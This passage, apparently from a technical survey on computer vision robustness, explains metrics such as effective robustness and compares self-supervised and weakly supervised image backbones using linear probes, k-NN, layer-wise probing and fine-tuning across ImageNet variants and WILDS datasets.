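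The drop in accuracy is also a net figure. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the images that a model gets right only before the change from those it gets right only afterwards, and the drop is the first share minus the second. A drop of 4 points can mean that 4% of answers went from right to wrong, or that 14% did while 10% went from wrong to right. This split requires the same image with and without the change, so it is possible with ImageNet-C but not with V2, R or Sketch.

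Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group of test images. The background-only cat-and-dog classifier from the last section has a worst-group accuracy of 0% on its original distribution because it gets every indoor dog wrong. The score can therefore reveal a reliance on background without a shifted test set, but it requires group labels and is noisy when groups are small.

None of these scores deals with the fact that better models usually do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. Judged by the drop, the first is more robust, and judged by OOD accuracy, the second is better. They propose effective robustness, which compares a model's OOD accuracy with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. For a model $f$ with ID accuracy $x$,

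$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \sigma\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts the result from the logit scale back to an accuracy. Researchers find $w$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to a set of ordinary models, with both accuracies on the logit scale. The scale matters because accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100%. Recht and colleagues also fitted a line to the raw accuracies on V2, and that line predicts a negative V2 accuracy for any model below about 18% on ImageNet.

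Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.5$ (invented numbers). An ID accuracy of 76% has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.65, and $\sigma(0.65)$ is about 66%, which is the predicted OOD accuracy. A model with 76% ID and 72% OOD accuracy therefore has an effective robustness of about +6 points. A second model falls from 90% to 85%. Its drop of 5 points is close to the first model's 4, but the line predicts 84.5% for it, so its effective robustness is only about half a point. Some papers use "effective robustness" to mean the plain accuracy drop, which would make these two models look almost the same, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

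Relative robustness is a model's OOD accuracy after an intervention minus its OOD accuracy before it. It is needed because an intervention can raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarial training, which trains on images altered to fool the model. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate than the original models.

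### Where the fitted line holds

Effective robustness is measured from a fitted line, so it is only as reliable as the fit. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted their lines to the 78 that had no special robustness training and no extra data. The $r^2$ (the share of variation that the line accounts for) was 1.00 for V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Most robustness techniques left models close to the line. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which were up to 2.1 points above the line on V2, though a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

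Miller and colleagues extended the test to more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour and other classical methods, and to other kinds of shift. The $R^2$ was 0.996 for V2 and 0.984 for FMoW. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, changing model size, training length or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. They also list iWildCam as a linear trend, but the evidence there is weaker. Models pretrained on ImageNet had an $R^2$ of 0.88, models trained from scratch had only 0.54, and the two groups followed different lines.

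Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of why a line might appear at all. Suppose that each image has a difficulty $d$, each model has a skill $s$, and the model gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the model's accuracy on that set is

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

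Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides gives a straight-line function of $s$. (This is the probit scale, which behaves much like the logit scale.) Since the same $s$ appears for both test sets, the two rescaled accuracies also lie on a straight line when plotted against each other:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1+v_1}{1+v_2}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{1+v_2}}$$

If the second set is harder on average but equally varied, the line has a slope of 1 and sits below the diagonal. Recht and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, not the true explanation. It still suggests when to expect departures from the line, since a single number for skill can't describe a model that has seen many sketches and is especially good at them.

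Camelyon17 is the clearest case where ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a linear relationship. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance for two classes, to 95%. Strong augmentation reduced the scatter, but neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed it. Without a linear fit, effective robustness cannot be computed, and the OOD accuracy of a single trained model on Camelyon17 is weak evidence about its method. The linear fit was also poor when Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images ($R^2$ = 0.44), but it was much better when the noise had the same covariance as the images ($R^2$ = 0.93).

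Robustness to synthetic corruption is a weak predictor of robustness to natural shift. Among models with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between effective robustness on corruptions and on V2. Corruptions may be more useful for finding fragile images than for ranking models. Wei and colleagues ranked photographs by the probability a model gave the right class under synthetic corruption, then checked for failures when a camera photographed the images on a screen. Across 44 classifiers under mild conditions, the 20% of photographs ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures, compared with 58% when they ranked photographs by the model's confidence on the clean image.

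### Choosing a baseline for a pretrained model

The line is fit to a set of ordinary models, but it isn't obvious which models count as ordinary when the backbone has its own pretraining set. Taori and colleagues used models trained only on ImageNet with labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use models trained from scratch on the same data as the head, and check in each experiment that the relationship is linear. With either line, a score above it could come from a better training method or from better pretraining images, as with the DINOv2 and iBOT scores on sketches. Taori and colleagues raise this problem for ImageNet-R, where some models trained on extra data scored up to 29 points above the line, since that data may have contained renditions.

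Even the choice of ID test set can reverse which models look more robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned images, using V2 as the OOD set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was measured on held-out YFCC images. Each group looks better when the ID test set suits the other group, because its ID accuracy is then low and the fitted line predicts low OOD accuracy for it.

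Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, with $\sigma(w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(x_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(x_2) + b)$. For CLIP models trained on a 15-million-image part of LAION, this cut the average effective robustness from 5.96 points to zero. On ImageNet-R, the $R^2$ of the fit across all the models rose from 0.22 to 0.98. The correction doesn't remove every gain, since some larger CLIP models that they downloaded still scored about 7 points above the prediction on ImageNet-R.

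This remedy is hard to apply to the big self-supervised models because it needs a labelled test set drawn from each training distribution. Shi and colleagues got theirs by matching captions to ImageNet class names, but DINOv3's Instagram images are private, and training on them used no captions. Comparing backbones that share a pretraining set avoids the problem but gives no information about the largest models.

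### Do small gains on ImageNet carry over?

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compares twelve published ResNet-50 backbones, all pretrained on ImageNet without labels. In a "benchmark lottery", a method looks like an advance because it happened to do slightly better on the benchmark everyone uses. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ImageNet for each backbone and tested them on five ImageNet variants. The table gives accuracy (%) for six of the twelve. MoCo here is a later version than the 2019 one, and OBoW trains a student to predict a teacher's summary of the image.

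| Backbone | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 2.3 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| OBoW | 72.8 | 59.8 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 3.3 |
| SimCLR | 67.5 | 52.8 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 1.1 |

Large differences in ImageNet accuracy between models persist on ReaL and V2. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 0.99 for both, mostly because the models span almost nine points on ImageNet. BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg are within 0.1 points of one another on ImageNet and within 0.2 points on V2, which is 20 photographs out of 10,000. Their order changes on V2, but their ImageNet scores were too close for the original order to mean much.

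DINO leads MoCo by 0.7 points on ImageNet but trails it by 5.5 on ImageNet-R and 6.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, so its small ImageNet lead did not predict the ranking on either. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy drops to about 0.6 for R, Sketch and A. With only twelve models, that figure is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.87), but the gap between MoCo and DINO is far too big to be sampling error in the test images. The ImageNet-A scores deserve less weight because all twelve backbones are below the bend in the curve. OBoW ranks first there with about 250 correct photographs out of 7,500, against about 180 for SwAV.

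The ranking also depends on how the variants' scores are combined into one number. MoCo ranks first and DINO fifth in an average weighted by the number of images. OBoW ranks first by geometric mean, almost entirely because of its lead on ImageNet-A, since this mean magnifies small differences between low scores.

Ozbulak and colleagues found no link between a method's family and its accuracy on the variants. They used each backbone as published, so the training recipes differ as well as the loss functions, and the results don't show why MoCo does so well on sketches. A contrastive loss alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because SimCLR also has one and came last on both R and Sketch.

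## Linear probes and nearest neighbours: testing frozen features under shift

The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch scores for the twelve ResNet-50 backbones come from linear probes. For each backbone, a linear classifier is trained on the frozen features of ImageNet photographs, then tested on both datasets without retraining. Most claims about the robustness of self-supervised features are based on this test, often alongside k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) classification.

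### One head for every test set

Siméoni and colleagues used a typical version of the protocol for DINOv3:

1. They run each photograph through the frozen backbone and keep the class token, a vector $h$ that has 4,096 numbers for the largest DINOv3.
2. They train a head on ImageNet's training photographs for ten epochs. The head has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and it predicts the class with the highest $w_c \cdot h + b_c$.
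3. They repeat this with 15 learning rates and two strengths of weight decay, and keep whichever of the 30 heads does best on ImageNet's validation photographs.
4. They apply that one head, unchanged, to V2, ReaL, ImageNet-R, Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C.

The linear head has about 4.1 million weights and the frozen backbone 6.7 billion, so the labels can influence only a tiny part of the system. Labels from the shifted sets influence neither the weights nor the choice of settings. If a researcher had picked the learning rate that worked best on Sketch, the Sketch score would no longer measure how the system does on images it wasn't prepared for.

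The validation score is slightly too high because the same photographs were used to choose the head. The bias should be small, since with 50,000 photographs the standard error of a score near 88% is only about 0.15 points, and the 30 heads probably make mostly the same mistakes. Other papers also commonly choose the best epoch on the set they report. For example, the ImageNet probe score in *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) is the best validation accuracy over 90 epochs. This bias matters more on small datasets, where *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) more safely chooses settings on a held-out part of the training data and then refits the head on all of it.

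"Linear probe" also refers to a second design. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice as pretraining on a large dataset such as ImageNet, training the probe on a second dataset such as CIFAR-10, and testing on held-out images from that second dataset. The test images differ from the pretraining data but come from the same dataset as the probe's training images. A high score therefore shows that the features suit CIFAR-10, but not whether a trained head still works under a shift. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* uses both designs, with one ImageNet head for all the shifted sets and a new head for each transfer dataset.

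### Why k-nearest neighbours runs beside the probe

Two backbones can get different linear-probe scores because one has better features or because its probe was trained with a better learning rate. A k-NN classifier has no learning rate, because it only compares features and counts votes. Under shift, it labels each test image by comparing it with stored ImageNet photographs instead of using a trained head. A sketch of a beagle gets the right label only if its features are close enough to those of beagle photographs for "beagle" to win the vote.

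k-NN still involves some choices. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* fixes k at 20 and gives each neighbour a vote of $\exp(s/0.07)$, where $s$ is its cosine similarity to the new image. Suppose that the nearest neighbour is a fox at similarity 0.9 and the next four are beagles at 0.8. The fox's vote is $e^{0.1/0.07}$, or about 4.2 times as large as one beagle's vote, so the fox narrowly wins. With equal votes the beagles would win four to one.

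Other papers use different k-NN settings, and some tune them. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) gives each neighbour an equal vote and reports the better result of k = 10 and k = 20. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of how to select satellite images for pretraining, uses a validation set for each dataset to choose k, the distance measure and which of the backbone's outputs to use. This search is much smaller than a sweep over learning rates, but it is still tuning.

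A linear probe usually scores higher than k-NN because it can learn to magnify small but useful directions in feature space and ignore large useless ones, while k-NN weights each direction by its size. After 300 epochs of pretraining, DINO with a small vision transformer gets 75.5% with a probe and 72.6% with k-NN, according to *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025). SimSiam, a simplified relative of BYOL, gets 70.4% and 61.4% with a ResNet-50. The larger gap between SimSiam's two scores suggests that its features hold a fair amount of class information in directions to which k-NN gives too little weight.

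*DINO-MX* (2025), which presents a toolkit for training DINO-style models, reports that k-NN beat linear probing by 10–25% on two medical datasets, and interprets this as a sign of complex, non-linear structure in the features. That may be right, but a badly scaled or badly tuned probe would produce the same result. The obvious way to distinguish the two explanations would be to train a probe with standardised features and a proper sweep of learning rates.

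Linear probes and nearest neighbours usually lead to the same conclusion. In *Less Is More*, every selected subset of satellite images gave better features than the full archive under both tests, although the tests ranked two of the selection methods in opposite orders for one pretraining objective.

### DINOv3 and its rivals on the ImageNet variants

Siméoni and colleagues ran their protocol on several large backbones. The table gives accuracy (%), except in the last column, which gives mean corruption error (lower is better). Franca and Web-DINO are self-supervised. Franca is the same size as DINOv2 and was trained on open datasets, while Web-DINO is about as large as DINOv3 and was trained on uncurated web images. SigLIP 2 and PEcore (the main version of Perception Encoder) are weakly supervised.

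| Backbone | Validation | V2 | ReaL | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C (error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 89.2 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 90.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
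| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |

Since the columns cover different numbers of classes, the fair comparisons are between models within a column.

DINOv3 is 12.6 points more accurate than DINOv2 on ObjectNet but only 1.1 points more accurate on the validation set, so validation accuracy alone would make the two models look nearly equivalent. The difference in gains isn't just because scores near the ceiling have less room to rise, since DINOv3 also makes about 38% fewer mistakes on ObjectNet and only about 9% fewer on the validation set.

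Franca trails DINOv2 by 2.5 points on ImageNet validation and by 25.2 on ImageNet-A. Some of the ImageNet-A gap arises because that test magnifies differences between models. Among the older models that Taori and colleagues measured, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, which would turn 2.5 points into roughly 20. This correction is rough because the slope may differ for these newer backbones. Franca's other deficits, such as 15.9 points on Sketch and 11.9 on ObjectNet, are also much larger than the one on validation.

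Web-DINO is 1.4 points behind DINOv2 on validation and 10.1 behind on ImageNet-A, but 3.3 ahead on ObjectNet. Robustness therefore doesn't seem to be a single quantity on which these two backbones can be ranked.

DINOv3 trails neither weakly supervised model by more than about a point on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and it has the lowest corruption error of the six models. On ImageNet-A it is 2.3 points ahead of SigLIP 2 and 2.1 behind PEcore. Siméoni and colleagues call this the first time a self-supervised model has matched weakly supervised and supervised ones on image classification. The table supports that claim for ImageNet's classes. It can't show why the models perform differently, because they differ in size, pretraining images and objective.

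Comparing scores from different papers needs more care. Oquab and colleagues' linear probe gave their largest DINOv2 model 86.5% on validation and 62.5% on Sketch. In the table here, a DINOv2 backbone of the same size scores 87.3% and 65.4%. Siméoni and colleagues enlarged the images for every model so that each backbone received 1,024 patches, which may account for part of the difference. A gap of two or three points on Sketch between two papers could come entirely from the protocol. Siméoni and colleagues also list supervised backbones trained on billions of labelled images, but they copied those scores from other papers and warn that they aren't directly comparable.

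### Splitting the drop between head and features

When a probe trained on photographs fails on sketches, the features may lack the information needed to recognise a sketched dog. Alternatively, they may contain it, but the probe may have learned to rely on something else, such as fur, that worked well on photographs.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, proposed a way to tell these apart. (This is a different Shi from the first author of the 2023 paper on effective robustness.) They keep the backbone frozen and train two heads on it, one on ID images and one on a small amount of labelled OOD data. Let $A$ be the ID-trained head's accuracy on ID test images, $B$ the same head's accuracy on OOD test images, and $C$ the OOD-trained head's accuracy on those OOD images. The accuracy drop, $A-B$, then splits into two parts:

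$$A-B=(C-B)+(A-C)$$

This is just adding and subtracting $C$. Head bias, $C-B$, is the OOD accuracy that a new head recovers, and shift sensitivity, $A-C$, is the loss that remains even with the new head. (The paper is one of those that use "effective robustness" for the plain drop.)

A clear example is MNIST-CIFAR, a set of synthetic images that each join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the ID images, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane, so a model can get every answer right using only the digit. In the OOD images the pairing is random and the task is to say whether the photograph shows a car or a plane, so a head that relies on the digit will be right about half the time.

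Shi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks from scratch on the ID images, using either supervised learning with labels, one of three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam), or one of four kinds of autoencoder. Autoencoders learn by compressing and rebuilding the image, also without labels, but the paper lists them separately. The table shows averages for the photograph task, in per cent or percentage points. The fourth, fifth and last columns come from the paper, and the others are calculated from these by addition and subtraction.

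| Training | ID accuracy | OOD, usual head | OOD, retrained head | Head bias | Accuracy drop | Shift sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-supervised | 99.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 | 34.8 | 48.5 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoder | 99.9 | 50.6 | 79.9 | 29.3 | 49.3 | 20.0 |
| Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 48.4 | 47.6 |

With the usual protocol, all three score about 51%, a drop of 48 or 49 points. When the head is trained on images in which the digit and photograph are unrelated, the self-supervised features reach 86.1%, while the supervised ones stay at 51.5%. The self-supervised backbones had kept information about the photograph that the head trained with the usual protocol did not use. The supervised backbones had never encoded that information in a form a linear classifier could use, because the digit alone was enough to predict the labels.

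The result depends heavily on the digit being a perfect cue. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with CdSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes in which the correlation between colour and shape can be adjusted. When colour predicted shape perfectly during training, a retrained head named the shape with 82.7% accuracy from self-supervised features and 44.0% from supervised ones (chance is 33.3%). When the correlation was less than perfect, a head retrained on either kind of features named the shapes perfectly. A few counterexamples in the training data were apparently enough to make the supervised network learn shape as well. Real training sets nearly always contain some counterexamples, so MNIST-CIFAR is more useful for showing that the two failures can be separated than for predicting how supervised networks behave.

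### Hospitals and satellite images

Results on real images are much less one-sided. Shi and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on Camelyon17 (tissue from different hospitals) and FMoW (satellite images), then used 10% of the original OOD test images to train the new head and the other 90% to test it. The Camelyon17 figures are ordinary accuracy, and the FMoW figures are accuracy in the worst region. The second and third columns can again be calculated from the others.

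| Dataset and training | ID accuracy | OOD, usual head | OOD, retrained head | Head bias | Shift sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17, self-supervised | 91.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Camelyon17, autoencoder | 86.7 | 55.2 | 86.9 | 31.7 | −0.2 |
| Camelyon17, supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| FMoW, self-supervised | 38.7 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| FMoW, autoencoder | 27.8 | 15.5 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
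| FMoW, supervised | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 6.9 | 37.7 |

On Camelyon17, self-supervised features with a retrained head beat supervised features by three points. That is about the size of the variation between training runs, which is notoriously large on this dataset. Autoencoder features are barely better than chance with the usual head but match the supervised features with a retrained one, so a researcher using only the standard probe would have discarded usable features.

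On FMoW, the supervised features are more accurate on shifted images, at 35.6% against 29.6% with a retrained head, and they also lead with the usual head. Shi and colleagues put more weight on shift sensitivity, which is 37.7 points for the supervised features and 9.1 for the self-supervised ones, and conclude that ID accuracy is a more reliable guide to performance elsewhere for self-supervised models. That is true of predictability, but the supervised model is more accurate on both familiar and shifted images, and its drop is larger mainly because its ID accuracy is so much higher. A model that is wrong most of the time everywhere also has a small shift sensitivity. The supervised model is the better backbone for satellite images here, although its ID score will badly overstate its accuracy under shift.

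They also made harder versions of both datasets by discarding training images until the label matched the hospital or region completely. Self-supervised features then overtook supervised ones on FMoW, 26.9% to 25.7%, and their lead on Camelyon17 grew to 7.5 points. BYOL went against the pattern on this version of Camelyon17, with a head bias of −2.2, meaning its new head did slightly worse than the old one. Head bias can be negative because the new head learns from far fewer images, so the measure combines the benefit of relevant data with the disadvantage of having little of it.

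### Is a retrained head still a test of generalisation?

Shi and colleagues want the OOD-trained head to become the standard way of testing representations under shift. The obvious objection is that if the head is trained on images from the new hospital, the test images are in distribution for that head. On Camelyon17, self-supervised features reach 89.8% with such a head, but a clinic without labelled slides of its own would get 81.0%.

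The objection is right about whole systems. The retrained score is closer to a test of learning from a few labels than of how a finished classifier handles unfamiliar data. The split may also make the test somewhat easy. The paper describes the 10% as a share of the test images and doesn't mention separating patients, so the new head may have trained on tissue from the same slides it was tested on.

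The retrained score is still informative about the backbone, because in these experiments the backbone was trained only on ID images and the shift is new to it. The MNIST-CIFAR result shows that retraining the head doesn't always help, since a new head got nothing useful from the supervised features. The retrained score is weaker evidence for a backbone like DINOv3, whose pretraining set probably contains drawings. Sketches would then be in distribution for a head retrained on them, and quite possibly for the backbone too.

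Retraining also recovers information from supervised networks more often than the MNIST-CIFAR results suggest. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, summarise earlier work that retrained only the last layer of a supervised network on target data and got good OOD accuracy, both when the training data contained misleading cues and when some classes were rare. A large head bias is therefore not unique to self-supervised features.

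Reporting both numbers is sensible. The usual head gives the accuracy a user gets without any new labels, and the retrained head gives an estimate of how much a few labels would help. If only the usual head scores low, the remedy is to collect labels or change the head's training images, which is cheaper than pretraining again. If both score low, the features are probably the problem. The head and the features can both contribute. For example, a frozen DINOv3 probe struggles with objects that appear without the things usually found alongside them, and *Stranger Things* (2026) found that better training images for the head narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

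### Which layer to probe

Everything so far used the output of the backbone's last layer. A vision transformer passes an image through a stack of blocks (40 in the largest DINOv3), and a probe can read the output of any block. The last layer is the natural choice for a network trained to do one task, but a less obvious one for a network reused on images unlike its pretraining set, because the late layers may have specialised.

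In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (March 2026) probed every layer of one supervised vision transformer with 86 million weights on 11 datasets. By OOD they mean unlike the pretraining images. On flowers, accuracy kept rising towards the last layer. On noisy or otherwise corrupted images, it peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. After they fine-tuned the network on each dataset, the last layer was best again, which fits the idea that the mismatch with pretraining caused the drop. They had no direct way to measure that mismatch, so they ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning. This is a rough measure, because a dataset can score low simply because it is hard.

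They also probed features inside the blocks. Each block contains an attention module and a small feedforward network, which expands the features to four times their width, applies a non-linear function (the activation), and shrinks them back. On images with Gaussian noise, probing right after the activation gave 61.9% accuracy, against 58.2% for the block output, each at its best layer. On plain CIFAR-10 it was worse, at 85.3% against 92.1%.

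The November follow-up by Odonnat and colleagues is far larger, with more than 144,000 probes, nearly 90,000 of them on 15 vision models and the rest on language models. The vision models include DINOv2, DINOv3, supervised transformers and AIMv2, which was trained to predict image patches and text in sequence. For each model and each of 18 image datasets, the researchers compared the standard probe with the best probe anywhere in the network. The best probe beat the standard one by up to about 10 points. Among models with about 300 million weights, the average gain was 4.4 points for the supervised transformer, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3.

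The gains from probing other layers grew with transfer difficulty, measured as a dataset's average error under the standard probe. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only orderings, was 0.87. Part of this correlation arises because datasets with more errors leave more room for improvement. DINOv3 already gets 99.7% on the flowers dataset with the standard probe, so another layer could gain at most 0.3 points there, compared with 40 points on a dataset with 40% errors. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained heads on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption got worse, the gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. The researchers say that their findings are observational, and that differences in architecture, objective and data could all contribute.

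The gains from probing the best layer are called "oracle" gains because that layer was chosen by test accuracy. A model with 24 blocks and eight places to probe in each has 192 candidates. On a test set of 2,000 images, the accuracy of a classifier that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so picking the highest of 192 scores favours layers that scored well partly by chance. The size of this bias is hard to estimate because neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. The oracle gains are upper limits that users of a backbone can't expect to reach in practice.

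Odonnat and colleagues also tested a practical rule that needs no search, which is to always probe the activation in the last block. It beat the standard probe in 63.7% of the 270 pairs of model and dataset and recovered about 42% of the gain from an oracle choice of where to probe. On the difficult sets from WILDS and DomainNet, it helped in 89% of 28 comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. These results may be slightly inflated, because they chose the rule after seeing which locations did best on the same datasets. The activation is also wider than the block output, so part of the gain may come from giving the probe more weights.

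There is little evidence that the rule helps DINOv3. In the model with 300 million weights, it gained 0.4 points on average across the 18 datasets, almost all of it from the animal-camera dataset iWildCam, where it gained 5.8. Without iWildCam the average gain is less than 0.1, and on aircraft and textures the rule lost 1.8 points each. Siméoni and colleagues probed the largest DINOv3 layer by layer and also concluded that the last layer was a good default. Accuracy on ImageNet and ObjectNet rose smoothly to the end, while tasks that depend on geometry, such as estimating depth, peaked around layer 32. Odonnat and colleagues found an exception in QuickDraw, a dataset of doodles, where the middle layers of DINOv3 beat the last one.

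Uselis and Oh chose which layer to use with held-out OOD images separate from the test images. On some datasets, a head trained only on ID images from an earlier layer did nearly as well as a last-layer head retrained on OOD images. On a set of celebrity faces with misleading cues, moving to an earlier layer raised OOD accuracy by about 20 points without any OOD training images for the head. The gains were smaller for vision transformers. With heads trained on OOD data, moving to an earlier layer gained transformers 1.1 and 1.3 points on two datasets and lost them 0.2 on a third, while ResNets gained 1.6 to 16.8 points.

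This still uses labelled OOD images, though only to choose a layer. Without them, a researcher would have to choose the layer using in-distribution images, on which the last layer tends to perform best. Benefiting from an earlier layer therefore requires either some labelled images from the new distribution or a good guess about how far it is from the original one.

### Which protocols predict which

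Testing every backbone with every protocol on every dataset takes a lot of compute, so a lighter test that predicts the others would be useful. Marks and colleagues took 26 self-supervised models, all ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 and all pretrained on ImageNet, and ranked them by five ImageNet scores: k-NN, a linear probe, and fine-tuning on all, 10% or 1% of the labels. They then ranked the same models on eleven other datasets and measured how well the rankings agreed. Their "out-of-domain" results come from training a new head or fine-tuning again on each dataset, so they measure transfer, not how well a single ImageNet head performs under shift.

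The linear probe and k-NN ranked the models almost identically on ImageNet (rank correlation 0.99) when the features were first normalised to give every dimension a similar scale. Normalisation made a large difference for some models, such as SimSiam, and none for DINO. Whether the features were normalised is worth checking before reading much into a gap like the one in *DINO-MX*.

On average, the linear probe best predicted model rankings on the other datasets (correlation 0.85), with k-NN just behind (0.84). When the new datasets had different classes from ImageNet, a model's k-NN rank on ImageNet predicted its k-NN rank on them with a correlation of 0.96, compared with only 0.62 for full fine-tuning on ImageNet. When the classes were the same but the style changed, for example to paintings or sketches, every protocol predicted rankings less well. This agrees with the results for the twelve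 ResNet-50 backbones, where MoCo was slightly behind DINO on photographs but well ahead on sketches.

Rankings also leave out the size of the differences between models. Ranking the six backbones in the DINOv3 table by validation accuracy and by ObjectNet accuracy gives a rank correlation of about 0.89, but two backbones that differ by 1.1 points in validation accuracy differ by 12.6 points on ObjectNet. Marks and colleagues make the same point about their own results. ImageNet scores can be a decent guide to which model will do better on a new dataset, but not to how well it will do.

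Researchers disagree about why some models do much better with fine-tuning than with a probe. Masked-image models such as MAE are the usual example. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) attributes this to the training objective, since these models spread information over the patches and a probe on a single vector misses much of it. It proposes an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch before it classifies. Marks and colleagues attribute the gap to the architecture instead. DINO and MoCo v3 exist in both ResNet and transformer versions, and the transformer versions also did relatively better with fine-tuning, although neither method uses masking. Two pairs are only suggestive evidence, and both explanations could be partly right.

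Accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a surprisingly poor predictor even of fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. Accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of the labels was a better predictor, as was probe accuracy. Several models with nearly the same fully fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet differed widely in accuracy after fine-tuning on other datasets.

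## Fine-tuning: better on familiar images, sometimes worse on shifted ones

Fine-tuning tests how good a starting point the pretrained weights are. It uses the same loss and labels as training from scratch and differs only in the initial weights. Because fine-tuning changes the pretrained features, the resulting score is only weak evidence about the original features.

Fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe on in-distribution images, and for years most robustness studies fine-tuned by default. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) tested whether this advantage holds under distribution shift.

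### Ten shifts

They trained heads on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones, choosing learning rates and stopping points by ID validation accuracy. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent. MoCo-v2 is a later version of MoCo pretrained on ImageNet, and MoCo-TP is a variant pretrained on unlabelled satellite images.

| Head-training images | Shifted images | Backbone | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
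| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | STL (similar classes, another source) | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (a close replica) | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | new subtypes of each class | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | new subtypes of each class | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | MoCo-TP | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, paintings, clip art | CLIP | 55.5 | 79.7 |
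| ImageNet | V2 | CLIP | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | R | CLIP | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | Sketch | CLIP | 40.5 | 46.4 |
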